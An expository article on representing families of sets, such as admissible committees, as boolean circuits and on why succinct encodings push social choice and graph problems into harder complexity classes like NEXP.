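# Encoding Families of Sets as Boolean Circuits, and Why It Makes Preference Problems Harder

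## Set families, boolean circuits and complexity classes

A family of sets is a collection of subsets of one finite set of objects, such as the committees that voters may choose from a slate of candidates, or the bundles of goods that an heir may receive. An algorithm can be given such a family either as a list of its sets or as a short description from which it works out whatever part of the family it needs. A standard choice for the short description is a boolean circuit, a network of logic gates. Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by the time or memory needed to solve them, and a question about a family can move into a far harder class when a circuit replaces the list. Many of the examples come from social choice, the theory of how groups reach decisions, where the alternatives that people rank are often sets.

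A town elects a committee of any size from 40 candidates, so there are $2^{40}$ possible committees, about 1.1 trillion. The town's statutes require at least one of candidates 1 and 2, the only accountants, to serve, and forbid candidates 3 and 4, who are married to each other, from serving together. Each rule allows three of the four ways of seating its pair, so 9/16 of all committees, or 618,475,290,624, satisfy both. The rules fit on two lines, but a list of the allowed committees, at 40 bits each, takes up about three terabytes. A voter who looked at one committee per second would need about 19,600 years to read the list before ranking any committees.

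So towns write down the rule instead of listing every committee it allows. Maly (2022) notes in *Ranking Sets of Objects* that the admissible alternatives in such elections are often given by a condition, such as a logical formula, which is normally exponentially smaller than the family it describes. The size of the family is also why he studies how to derive a ranking of committees from each voter's ranking of the 40 candidates, subject to axioms that the derived ranking should satisfy.

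### Sets as bit strings, rules as circuits

The 40 candidates form the *ground set*, the finite set of objects from which the sets are made. The admissible committees form the *family of sets*. Each committee corresponds to a string of 40 bits, its *characteristic vector*, with a 1 in position i if candidate i serves and a 0 otherwise. For example, the committee {2, 3, 7} has the vector 0110001 followed by 33 zeros.

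A boolean circuit takes bits as input and passes them through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The output of a gate may feed any number of later gates, but the wiring contains no cycles, so anyone can evaluate the circuit in one pass from the inputs to the final gate. Four gates are enough for the town's statute. Write $x_1, \dots, x_{40}$ for the bits of the characteristic vector:

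| Gate | Computes | Committee {2, 3, 7} | Committee {1, 3, 4} |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $g_2$ | $x_3$ AND $x_4$ | 0 | 1 |
| $g_3$ | NOT $g_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| $g_4$ (output) | $g_1$ AND $g_3$ | 1 | 0 |

The circuit accepts the first committee. It rejects the second because that committee includes both members of the married couple, although it does have an accountant. The inputs $x_5$ to $x_{40}$ are unused, since the statute sets no condition on those candidates. This circuit tests one set at a time. A circuit can also encode a family by returning individual bits of the written-out list of its sets.

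### Why a shorter input makes a harder problem

Complexity theorists measure an algorithm's running time as a function of the length of its input. An algorithm runs in time $t(n)$ if it takes at most $t(n)$ steps on every input of n bits, so $t(n)$ bounds the worst case. Running time is *polynomial* if it is at most $n^k$ for some constant k, and *exponential* if it is at most $2^{n^k}$ for some constant k. For n = 40, $n^2$ is 1,600 and $2^n$ is over a trillion.

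How hard it is to decide whether any admissible committee exists depends on how the family is encoded. Suppose first that the input is a string of $2^{40}$ bits, one for each conceivable committee, with a 1 for each admissible one. An algorithm can scan the string for a 1 in at most $2^{40}$ steps, which is linear in the input length. Now suppose that the input is the circuit, whose description takes about a hundred bits. The obvious algorithm tries all $2^{40}$ vectors, which takes about as many steps as before, but that number is now exponential in the input length. Ryan Williams uses this example in a guest article for Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 71* (2011), contrasting the trivial task of finding a 1 in a string with circuit satisfiability, the standard hard problem of deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1.

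The difference may be more than bookkeeping, because an algorithm given the circuit can use information about how the bits are computed, which is missing from the row itself. For the town's statute, inspecting the four gates settles the question. Most families have no small circuit. There are $2^{2^{40}}$ families over 40 candidates, and descriptions of a thousand bits can distinguish at most $2^{1000}$ of them. A family with a small circuit must therefore have considerable structure, and, as Maly observes, this structure may make a question easier. Whether a short description makes a problem harder depends on whether some algorithm can exploit the structure of *every* small circuit. Settling this takes a separate argument for each problem, using complexity classes.

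### The classes

All the classes below contain yes-or-no questions.

P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Checking whether a given circuit accepts a given committee is in P, because it takes one pass through the gates.

NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs, meaning proofs of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, deciding whether a given circuit accepts at least one committee is in NP, because an accepted committee proves that the answer is yes. coNP is the class of problems whose no-answers have short proofs. Deciding whether a circuit accepts every committee is in coNP, because a rejected committee proves that the answer is no.

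The second level of the polynomial hierarchy nests one such search inside another. A problem is in Π₂ᵖ if it has the form "for every short x there is a short y such that a polynomial-time check succeeds". For example, suppose the odd-numbered candidates live north of the river and the even-numbered ones south of it, and the problem is to decide whether every selection of northern candidates can be completed to an admissible committee by adding southern ones. Under the town's statute it can, because including candidate 2 and excluding candidate 4 satisfies both conditions regardless of the northern selection. For an arbitrary circuit, there may be no single southern selection that works for every northern one, and a proof would seem to need a separate southern selection for each of the exponentially many northern ones. Problems of the reverse form, "there is an x such that for every y", make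 up Σ₂ᵖ.

Each of these classes has an exponential-time counterpart. EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. One example is deciding whether a given program halts within k steps, where k is written in binary. Forty binary digits are enough to write a trillion, so simulating the program for k steps takes time exponential in the length of the input. If k were written as a row of k strokes, the same simulation would take polynomial time, so here too a shorter description makes the problem harder.

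NEXP contains the problems whose yes-answers have exponentially long proofs that an algorithm can check in exponential time. For example, suppose a second small circuit takes the vectors of two committees and outputs 1 if they refuse to share a meeting room. A room plan is workable if it never puts such a pair together, and the problem is whether the town has a workable plan for all $2^{40}$ possible committees and three rooms. The proof is the plan itself, with $2^{40}$ entries, and checking it means running the circuit on about $6 \times 10^{23}$ pairs. coNEXP contains the problems whose no-answers have such proofs. One is whether every room plan fails, since a workable plan proves that the answer is no. Π₂ᴱ is defined like Π₂ᵖ, but with exponentially long x and y. An example is whether every workable plan for the committees that include candidate 1 can be extended to a workable plan for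 all committees.

P lies inside both NP and coNP, which lie inside Π₂ᵖ. Π₂ᵖ lies inside EXP because exponential time is enough to try every short x with every short y. EXP lies inside both NEXP and coNEXP, which lie inside Π₂ᴱ. Inclusion alone does not imply that two classes differ.

### Reductions, hardness and completeness

A *reduction* from problem A to problem B is an algorithm that converts every input of A into an input of B with the same answer. If the conversion takes polynomial time, a fast algorithm for B gives a fast one for A, so B is at least as hard as A, up to a polynomial.

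Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, which graph theorists call a clique. The problem 3-SAT reduces to this one. An input of 3-SAT is a formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables by OR, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses at once. A formula with 300 clauses becomes a network of 900 users, one for each of the three entries in each clause. Two users are friends if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as "$x$" and "not $x$" would. A clique of 300 therefore contains one entry from every clause without contradiction, and making those entries true satisfies the formula. Conversely, a satisfying assignment makes at least one entry true in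 each clause, and choosing one true entry per clause gives 300 mutual friends. Checking whether two users are friends requires looking at only two entries of the formula, however long it is, and this locality is what matters when the inputs are circuits.

A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, and *complete* for the class if it also belongs to the class. 3-SAT, clique and circuit satisfiability are all NP-complete, along with tens of thousands of other problems by Fortnow's count, so either all of them have polynomial-time algorithms or none does. To prove a new problem hard, one reduces a known hard problem to it, not the other way around.

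### What follows from the time hierarchy theorem

Reductions compare the difficulty of problems, but they cannot on their own prove that any problem is hard in absolute terms (Bun, 2023, *Lecture Notes 5*). To prove absolute hardness, complexity theorists rely on the time hierarchy theorem, which Trevisan (2014) describes in *Notes for Lecture 2* as essentially the only known way to prove that particular problems are outside P.

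The version for ordinary algorithms is the easier one. Arora's *Lecture 3* illustrates it by separating linear time from quadratic time. Number all programs $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$ so that each appears infinitely often. Let D be the program that, on input i, runs $M_i$ on i for somewhat more than linear time, stops well short of quadratic time, and outputs the opposite of any answer it gets. D runs in quadratic time. Any linear-time program appears in the list as $M_i$ for some i large enough that D can finish simulating it on input i. D then outputs the opposite answer, so the two programs disagree on i. Therefore no linear-time program solves the problem that D solves. This method of ruling out every program in a list, each on its own input, is called diagonalization.

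NP and NEXP need a version for *nondeterministic* algorithms, which guess a proof, check it, and accept if at least one guess works. Write NTIME[t] for the problems that such algorithms solve in time proportional to t(n). NP is then the union of the classes NTIME[$n^k$], and NEXP the union of the classes NTIME[$2^{n^k}$]. The theorem, as Chen (2025) gives it in *Lecture Notes*, reads:

NTIME[f(n)] ⊊ NTIME[g(n)] whenever f(n+1) = o(g(n)),

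where the condition means that g(n) outgrows every constant multiple of f(n+1), and both functions are ones that a machine can itself compute within the time they allow.

Simply reversing the answer fails here. To accept exactly when $M_i$ rejects, D would have to confirm that *all* guesses of $M_i$ fail, and a single guess cannot do that. Chen's proof delays the reversal instead. It uses inputs that consist only of ones, so that only the length matters, and assigns each $M_i$ a range of lengths from some $n_i$ to an exponentially greater length. At every length n in the range except the last, the new problem H has the same answer as $M_i$ at length n+1, which is where the n+1 in the condition comes from. At the last length, an algorithm has time to try all the guesses of $M_i$ at length $n_i$, and H has the opposite of that answer. If $M_i$ solved H, its answer at $n_i$ would equal its answer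 at $n_i+1$, hence at $n_i+2$, and so on to the end of the range, where it would equal the opposite of its answer at $n_i$, a contradiction.

NP is strictly smaller than NEXP. Every NP problem lies in NTIME[$2^n$], because $2^n$ outgrows all polynomials, and NTIME[$2^n$] is strictly smaller than NTIME[$4^n$], which is part of NEXP. If some NEXP-hard problem had a polynomial-time algorithm, every problem in NEXP would reduce to it and so lie in P, and hence in NP, which is impossible. **A NEXP-hard problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm**, whether or not P equals NP. By the same argument, it doesn't have short proofs for its yes-answers. Polynomial-time algorithms are also impossible for coNEXP-hard problems, because exchanging yes and no makes them NEXP-hard, and for Π₂ᴱ-hard problems, because Π₂ᴱ contains NEXP.

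The lower bound is in fact exponential. A reduction may stretch an input of length n to length $n^k$, so a NEXP-hard problem needs at least about $2^{n^\delta}$ time, for some δ > 0 that depends on the reduction. Much stronger bounds hold for particular problems. Williams, in Hemaspaandra's column, considers 3-SAT where a circuit with n inputs encodes a formula of $2^n$ bits. A nondeterministic algorithm can write out the formula, guess an assignment and check it in $2^n$ steps times a polynomial. No algorithm can improve on $2^n$ by more than a polynomial factor, because every problem in NTIME[$2^n$] reduces to this one using circuits with barely more than n inputs, and a larger saving would contradict the hierarchy theorem.

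### What still depends on P ≠ NP

NP-complete, coNP-complete and Π₂ᵖ-complete problems have no such guarantee. They have polynomial-time algorithms if and only if P = NP. For Π₂ᵖ, this is because if P = NP, the inner question "is there a y?" can be answered in polynomial time, which leaves a coNP question, and coNP also equals P.

P ≠ NP was still unproved on December 3, 2026, when Computational Complexity published Fortnow's account of the problem. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Another complexity theorist, Aaronson (2026), put his confidence at 96 percent in late November in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 percent after one result that autumn, then raised it by a point after another.

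The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis lowered it. This 1999 conjecture says that 3-SAT with n variables needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant c > 0. In October 2026, the AI company OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, up to a polynomial factor. This grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for every c > 0, but much faster than any polynomial. The algorithm also doesn't speed up NP problems in general, because reductions to 3-SAT often multiply the number of variables. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, so it changes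 nothing in practice.

A point of Aaronson's confidence was restored by a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply instead of computing with AND, OR and NOT. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the separation does not carry over to the ordinary complexity classes, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than boolean ones.

Whether EXP = NEXP is an open question, but P = NP would imply that they are equal. The argument reverses the effect of short descriptions by lengthening the input. Consider a NEXP problem whose proofs take $2^{n^k}$ steps to check, and append $2^{n^k}$ zeros to every input. The check takes polynomial time in the new length, so the padded problem is in NP and, if P = NP, also in P. An algorithm that is polynomial in the padded length is exponential in the original length, so the original problem is in EXP.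 A proof that EXP ≠ NEXP would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. Without such a proof, NEXP-complete problems might need only exponential time, but the known deterministic algorithms for them take far longer. Trying every proof of length $2^n$ takes about $2^{2^n}$ steps. A simulation that Bernardo Subercaseaux derived from the new 3-SAT algorithm, which Computational Complexity also reports, reduces the exponent from order $2^n$ to order $2^n(\log n)^3/\sqrt{n}$.

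## How a circuit encodes a family of sets

A circuit can encode a family by testing whether a given set belongs to it, as the circuit for the town's statute does, or by returning any requested bit of the written-out list of sets. Both kinds of circuit describe the family completely, but they make different questions easy, and a hardness result for one does not always hold for the other.

### The list encoding

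Maly uses a family of two sets as his example, {1,2} and {1,2,4}, over the ground set {1,2,3,4}. Their characteristic vectors are 1100 and 1101, and writing one after the other gives the string 11001101. Number its positions from 0 to 7 and write each number with three binary digits $b_2 b_1 b_0$. Three gates are then enough to compute every bit of the string:

(NOT $b_1$) OR ($b_2$ AND $b_0$)

| Position | $b_2 b_1 b_0$ | Set and object | NOT $b_1$ | $b_2$ AND $b_0$ | Output |
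|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | {1,2}, object 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | {1,2}, object 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 010 | {1,2}, object 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 011 | {1,2}, object 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | {1,2,4}, object 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 101 | {1,2,4}, object 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | {1,2,4}, object 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 111 | {1,2,4}, object 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The formula works because $b_2$ selects the set and $b_1 b_0$ selects the object. Objects 1 and 2 have $b_1 = 0$ and belong to both sets. Object 3 belongs to neither. Object 4 has $b_1 = b_0 = 1$ and belongs only to the set with $b_2 = 1$.

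A circuit of this kind is a *list encoding* of the family. It needs only about $\log_2 N$ inputs to specify a position in an N-bit string, so it can be exponentially smaller than the string.

The string alone does not determine the family, because its meaning depends on the number of objects. Over two objects, 11001101 encodes {1,2}, the empty set, {1,2} again and {2}. Over eight objects, it encodes the single set {1,2,5,6,8}. In his proofs, Maly therefore writes the number of objects in binary before the characteristic vectors. One way to mark where the number ends is to double every digit and add 01 at the end, so that 4, or 100 in binary, becomes 11000001. The whole input is then 1100000111001101, and the circuit has to compute the first eight bits as well.

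Maly's formal definition gives the circuit two output gates, which may be called the length output and the bit output. The circuit represents a string w if two conditions hold for every input number i:

- the length output is 1 exactly when i ≤ |w|, where |w| is the number of bits in w;
- whenever the length output is 1, the bit output equals the i-th bit of w.

Positions in the definition start at 1. In the example they start at 0, so the condition becomes i < |w|. The *succinct version* of a problem is the same yes-or-no question about w, but with the circuit as the input.

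The length output matters because a circuit with p inputs always has $2^p$ positions, and a string may be shorter. Suppose the family also contains {1,2,3}. The string 110011011110 has 12 bits and needs four position digits, which allow 16 positions. The bit output can be (NOT $b_1$) OR ($b_2$ AND $b_0$) OR ($b_3$ AND NOT $b_0$), and the length output can be NOT ($b_3$ AND $b_2$), which is 0 from position 12 onwards. Without the length output, the last four positions would add {1,2,3,4} to the family. Returning zeros there would instead add the empty set, which Maly excludes from the families he ranks. *A Survey of the Complexity of Succinctly Encoded Problems* (2016) needs no length output because it considers only strings whose length is a power of two. The string is then the circuit's *truth table*, the sequence of its outputs over all inputs.

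### The membership encoding

The family {1,2}, {1,2,4} also has the description

$x_1$ AND $x_2$ AND NOT $x_3$,

where $x_1, \dots, x_4$ are the bits of a characteristic vector. This is a *membership encoding*: the circuit takes a set and outputs 1 if the set is in the family. It ignores $x_4$, because the family contains {1,2} both with and without object 4. Its truth table, in order from 0000 to 1111, is 0000000000001100, with ones only at 1100 and 1101. The two circuits have three gates each, but their truth tables are different strings with different lengths. Over n objects, the membership truth table always has $2^n$ bits, however small the family is, while the list has n bits per set.

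Once the order of the objects is fixed, a family has only one membership truth table, but it has many lists because the sets can come in any order and can repeat. For example, 11011100 lists the same two sets.

The encodings also differ in which circuits are valid inputs. Every circuit with n inputs and one output is the membership encoding of some family. A circuit with two outputs may not represent any string, because its length output may switch from 0 back to 1. Checking that this never happens is coNP-complete. To prove hardness, take any circuit D, add a new leading position digit, and let the length output be 1 exactly when the new digit is 1 and D accepts the remaining digits. The length output is 0 at position 0, so the new circuit is valid only if the length output is 0 everywhere, which happens exactly when D accepts nothing.

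### Who uses which

Work on voting and games often uses the membership encoding, because a rule usually tests whether a given set qualifies. *The Complexity of Testing Properties of Simple Games* (Freixas, Molinero and colleagues, 2018) covers yes-or-no voting systems, in which a rule determines which coalitions of yes-voters can pass a bill. The paper considers rules given as a list of the winning, losing, minimal winning or maximal losing coalitions, or as a boolean formula that is true for the winning ones. The length of a list depends heavily on which coalitions it contains. In one of the paper's examples, the voters form pairs, and a bill passes if both members of some pair support it. With 40 voters, there are 20 minimal winning coalitions, 1,048,576 maximal losing ones and more than a trillion winning ones. A formula with 20 ANDs and 19 ORs describes the same rule.

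In judgment aggregation, a group answers several connected yes-or-no questions, and a constraint determines which combinations of answers are allowed. *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (2018) studies cases where the constraint is a DNNF circuit, which is a restricted type of circuit. This is again a membership encoding, in which the objects are the questions and each set contains the questions answered yes. The conditions that motivate Maly's work are also membership encodings, but his hardness proofs use lists.

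Dunne's *On Concise Encodings of Preferred Extensions* describes two ways to encode the family of preferred extensions of an argument system. An argument system consists of n arguments and a record of which attacks which. A preferred extension is a maximal set of arguments that do not attack each other and that together counterattack every attacker. The first encoding is a table with n bits per set, in which the bit for argument j of set i is at position (i − 1)n + j. The second is a propositional function that is true on exactly the member sets.

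Dunne asks for an encoding that is short, meaning polynomial in n, and that allows a quick test of whether a given set is in the family. The table allows the quick test but can be far too long, because some systems have on the order of $3^{n/3}$ preferred extensions, or about 3.5 billion for 60 arguments. The argument system itself is short, but testing a set against it is coNP-complete. Dunne proves that, unless NP = coNP, no encoding, including a membership circuit, has both properties if an NP algorithm can also verify that it is correct for a given system. Otherwise, an NP algorithm could guess the encoding, verify it and run the quick test, and so answer a coNP-complete question. This obstacle doesn't apply to stable extensions, which are the conflict-free sets that attack every argument outside them, because the attack record directly gives a short circuit that checks both conditions.

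### Translating between the encodings

The comparisons in this subsection are derived from the definitions and are not published theorems. They assume that the number n of objects is known and is at most the size of the circuit.

A membership circuit C becomes a list circuit if one member of the family, with vector a, is known. The list runs through all $2^n$ vectors v. Where C accepts v, the list contains v, and where C rejects v, the list contains a instead. The bit for object j in entry v is

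(C(v) AND $v_j$) OR (NOT C(v) AND $a_j$).

With a = 1100, the example family becomes a 64-bit string of fifteen copies of 1100 and one of 1101, which lists the right family with repetitions. The new circuit contains C, a selector whose size is proportional to n, and, if n is not a power of two, some gates that divide the position by n. For the town's statute, committee {1} can serve as the known member. The list has 40 × $2^{40}$ bits, so 46 binary digits are enough to specify a position, and several hundred gates compute any bit of the list.

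Without a known member, a polynomial-time algorithm can turn every membership circuit into a list circuit only if P = NP. With such an algorithm, checking the length output at a single position would show whether the family is empty, which would solve circuit satisfiability.

To test membership from a list, one must decide whether some entry equals the given set. This problem is in NP, because the number of a matching entry is a short proof. It is NP-complete even with two objects. For any circuit D, let entry i of the list be {1,2} if D accepts i and {1} if it doesn't. Then {1,2} is in the family exactly when D is satisfiable.

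Over two objects there are only 16 families, so a small membership circuit always exists and the difficulty is finding it. Over more objects, there may be no small one. Suppose the objects are the bit positions of a 3-SAT formula of some fixed length, so each set is a string that may encode a formula. A list circuit can take a formula and an assignment as input and return the formula if the assignment satisfies it, or one fixed satisfiable formula otherwise. This circuit has polynomial size and, over all inputs, lists exactly the satisfiable formulas. A membership circuit for the same family would decide 3-SAT for formulas of that length. If such circuits had polynomial size at every length, all NP problems would have polynomial-size circuits. Nobody has ruled that out, and ruling it out would prove P ≠ NP.

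| Question | List encoding | Membership encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Is the family non-empty? | evaluate the length output once | NP-complete |
| Is a given set in the family? | NP-complete | evaluate the circuit once |
| Do two circuits describe the same family? | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

In the last row, two lists are equal if for every entry of either list there is a matching entry in the other, which has the form of a Π₂ᵖ question. Two membership circuits describe different families if some set is in one family but not the other, and that set is a short proof of a no-answer.

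*A Survey of the Complexity of Succinctly Encoded Problems* reports the same pattern for circuits, which it calls "predicative" because they test elements, and "constructive" descriptions, which build a set from smaller ones. One constructive description is an integer expression such as {0, $a_1$} + {0, $a_2$} + … + {0, $a_r$}, which represents the set of all sums formed by choosing one number from each pair. This set is never empty, but deciding whether it contains a given number B is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. Deciding whether two descriptions represent the same set is Π₂ᵖ-complete for integer expressions and coNP-complete for circuits.

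Therefore, if a problem is hard for membership circuits that come with a known member, it is also hard for list circuits, provided that repeated entries are allowed, but the converse does not follow. Maly's hardness proofs produce list circuits, so they do not by themselves show that the same problems are hard when a statute or formula describes the family.

### Most families have no short circuit

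The earlier count of short descriptions can also be made in gates. *Boolean Circuit Complexity of Regular Languages* (2014) gives an explicit bound. Circuits with n inputs, m outputs and at most C gates compute at most

$9^{C+n}\,(C+n)^{C+m}$

different functions. Consider families of 32,768 sets over 32 objects, whose lists have $2^{20}$ bits, or 1,048,576. A list circuit has 20 inputs and two outputs. With at most 1,000 gates, the bound is below $2^{13,248}$, against $2^{1,048,576}$ strings of that length. Allowing 52,000 gates still covers fewer than one string in $2^{60,000}$. Since a family can be listed in any order, one might hope that a clever order helps. There are about $2^{604,000}$ such families even if order is ignored, so almost none of them has a 1,000-gate circuit in any order.

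The worst case is known quite precisely. Let L(n) be the number of gates that the hardest function of n bits needs, which is the same as the hardest string of $2^n$ bits. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that L(n) is of order $2^n/n$, and Oleg Lupanov later closed the remaining constant factor. Frandsen and Miltersen (2005), in *Reviewing Bounds on the Circuit Size of the Hardest Functions*, proved

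$$\frac{2^n}{n}\left(1+\frac{\log n}{n}-O\!\left(\frac1n\right)\right)\le L(n)\le\frac{2^n}{n}\left(1+3\,\frac{\log n}{n}+O\!\left(\frac1n\right)\right),$$

and Yamamoto, in *A tighter lower bound on the circuit size*, raised the coefficient of log n/n in the lower bound from 1 to 2. Frandsen and Miltersen's lower bound comes from rewriting a circuit as a program for a simple machine that keeps its intermediate results on a stack. A circuit with s gates becomes s logical operations and s + 1 instructions that put an input or an earlier result on the stack. Each of the latter must name its source, which takes about log(n + s) bits, so the program has at most (s + 1)(7 + log(n + s)) bits. Since there are $2^{2^n}$ functions, some function needs a program of at least $2^n$ bits, and solving for s gives roughly $2^n/n$.

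A circuit can always encode a string of $2^n$ bits with about $2^n/n$ gates, but for most strings, describing the circuit takes no fewer bits than the string has. As Williams (2016) puts it in *Topics in Circuit Complexity*, the wiring between the gates encodes the string. His construction cuts the string into blocks so short that few different blocks are possible, computes each possible block once, and connects each place in the string to the right one. A string of $2^{20}$ bits has 131,072 blocks of eight bits, but only 256 different blocks of that length are possible, so nearly all of the gates select a place and connect it to its block.

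Hard strings are common but difficult to produce. Williams's simplest method tries every function of n bits and, for each one, tries circuits in order of size until one computes the function. It then keeps the function that needed the largest circuit. This takes time $2^{O(2^n)}$, far more than the length of the string.

### A regular family

Few families have short circuits, but those that people define by a rule often do. The standard constraint in committee elections, for example, is that the committee has exactly k members. *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making* (2023) writes it as $\mathcal{F} = \{W \subseteq C : |W| = k\}$, where C is the set of candidates. For 40 candidates and k = 20, this family contains 137,846,528,820 committees, and listing them at one bit per candidate takes about 689 gigabytes.

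A membership circuit adds the 40 bits and compares the total with 20, which takes a few hundred gates. The same paper covers elections in which candidates belong to separate groups and the number elected from each group must lie between two quotas. A circuit can check these quotas with one counter per group.

The list circuit is a little harder to build. The general translation works, with the first k candidates as the known member, but it produces many repetitions. The circuit can avoid them by computing each committee directly from its number. It goes through the candidates in order and, for each one, compares the number with the count of committees that include that candidate and agree with the choices so far, which is a binomial coefficient. If the number is smaller, the candidate is in. Otherwise the candidate is out, and the circuit subtracts the count from the number.

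With four objects and k = 2, the sets in order are 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 and 0011, numbered from 0. To find set number 4, the circuit first compares 4 with 3, the number of sets that contain object 1. Since 4 is not below 3, object 1 is out, and subtracting 3 leaves 1. Of the sets without object 1, two contain object 2, and 1 is below 2, so object 2 is in. One of the remaining sets contains object 3, and 1 is not below 1, so object 3 is out, and subtracting 1 leaves 0. Object 4 must then be in, which gives 0101. For n objects, the procedure takes n steps on numbers of at most n bits, with the binomial coefficients hardwired, so the circuit has polynomial size.

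### Ground sets of exponential size

A membership circuit has one input for each object, so a ground set of a million objects needs a million inputs. The circuit can be exponentially smaller than the number of sets it encodes, but it can't be smaller than the number of objects. A list circuit has inputs only for the digits of a position, so it can be exponentially smaller than the number of objects too.

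Suppose there are $2^{20}$ objects and $2^{20}$ sets, both numbered from 0, and set i contains all objects with numbers up to i. The position has 40 digits, 20 for the set and 20 for the object, and about a hundred gates are enough to compare the two numbers. The explicit list has $2^{40}$ bits, or 137 gigabytes. A membership circuit takes a set's characteristic vector as input, which here has over a million bits, so translating the hundred-gate circuit into a membership circuit cannot keep it small.

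Researchers use a circuit of this shape, with separate inputs for the number of a set and the number of an object, to study the *VC dimension*. This is the size of the largest group of objects for which every subset of the group is the intersection of the group with some set in the family. A group of d objects has $2^d$ subsets, and each requires a different set in the family, so a family of $2^n$ sets has VC dimension at most n. A proposed group is therefore short to write down even when there are $2^n$ objects. This keeps the problem of deciding whether the dimension is at least k within the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, because the question is whether there is a group such that for every subset of it there is a matching set in the family. Mossel and Umans, in *On the Complexity of Approximating the VC Dimension*, showed that for a family encoded by a small circuit, even approximating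 the dimension to within any constant factor below 2 is hard for that level.

A ranking of the objects has no such short form, since a ranking of $2^{20}$ objects has over a million places. A voter's ranking would be exponentially longer than the circuit. When the ranking is part of the problem, Maly fixes it as the order in which the objects appear in the characteristic vectors, so it adds nothing to the input. His hardness proofs use ground sets of this exponential size.

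## Graph and satisfiability problems given by circuits, 1983 to 1986

Complexity theorists first used circuits as inputs in order to describe graphs. Each edge of a graph joins two vertices, so the edges form a family of two-element sets over the ground set of vertices. In *Succinct representations of graphs*, Galperin and Wigderson (1983) studied circuits that take the binary numbers of two vertices and output 1 if an edge joins them. Like a membership encoding, such a circuit tests one set at a time, but it reads the numbers of the vertices instead of a characteristic vector, so n digits per vertex are enough for $2^n$ vertices. Its truth table is the graph's *adjacency matrix*, which has a row and a column for every vertex and a 1 wherever an edge joins the row's vertex to the column's vertex.

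*Hardness of Monadic Second-Order Formulae over Succinct Graphs* (Gamard, Goubault-Larrecq and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 15 vertices, numbered 0 to 14, and an edge from x to y if y = ⌊x/2⌋ + 8. Vertices 0 and 1 therefore have edges to 8, vertices 2 and 3 to 9, and so on up to 14, the root of a binary tree with eight leaves. In binary, the rule drops the last digit of x and puts a 1 in front. The circuit only checks that y starts with 1 and that its other three digits equal the first three of x, which takes 18 gates. The same kind of tree with $2^{20}-1$ vertices takes 114 gates, while its adjacency matrix has about 1.1 trillion entries. The description also includes the number of vertices, which need not be a power of two.

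A graph with such a short description must be very regular. In *Succinct Encodings of Graph Isomorphism*, Das, Scharpfenecker and Torán (2015) recount the hope that algorithms could use this regularity to solve problems faster. But Galperin and Wigderson could not find a single "nontrivial" graph property that an algorithm can test in polynomial time from the circuit.

### Does the graph have an edge?

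An algorithm given the matrix answers this question by looking for a 1, but the question is NP-complete when the input is the circuit. It is in NP because the numbers of two joined vertices are a short proof that an edge exists.

To prove hardness, take any circuit D with n inputs, and build a graph whose vertices have numbers of n + 1 binary digits. Call vertex 00…0 the hub. For every string a of n bits, let the vertex 1a stand for a. Join the hub to 1a if D accepts a, and draw no other edges. The circuit for this graph outputs 1 on the input (u, v) if

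- u is the hub, v starts with 1, and D accepts the remaining digits of v, or
- the same holds with u and v exchanged.

The circuit consists of two copies of D and some comparisons, so an algorithm can write it down in polynomial time. The graph has an edge from the hub to 1a if D accepts a, and no edges if D accepts nothing. It therefore has an edge exactly when D is satisfiable, so a fast test for this would solve circuit satisfiability.

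Suppose D has two inputs and computes $a_1$ AND NOT $a_2$. It accepts only the input 10, so the graph has eight vertices and one edge, between 000 and 110.

### The general condition

The proof works because the edges at the hub are the only thing in doubt, and a single one of them decides the answer. Galperin and Wigderson turned this into a condition that covers many properties at once, which *A Survey of the Complexity of Succinctly Encoded Problems* states in terms of *t-critical* graphs. A graph is t-critical for a property Q if

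- it has at most a constant multiple of t vertices,
- no edge joins vertex t to any of the vertices 1, …, t − 1,
- it does not have property Q, and
- it acquires Q as soon as one or more of these missing edges are present, whichever they are.

If small circuits describe t-critical graphs for every t, and an algorithm can produce those circuits in polynomial time, then testing whether a graph given by a circuit has property Q is NP-hard. The proof sets t = $2^n$ + 1, lets the first $2^n$ vertices represent the possible inputs of the circuit D, and joins vertex t to each vertex whose input D accepts.

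For the property of having an edge, t isolated vertices are enough. For connectedness, meaning that there is a path between every two vertices, the first t − 1 vertices can form a path while vertex t stays isolated, since any edge from t to the path connects the graph. The graph for triangles has one extra vertex h, joined to all of the vertices 1, …, t. This star has no triangle, but adding an edge between vertex t and some vertex i completes the triangle i, t, h. The same star is t-critical for containing a cycle, and for needing more than two colours when joined vertices must have different colours.

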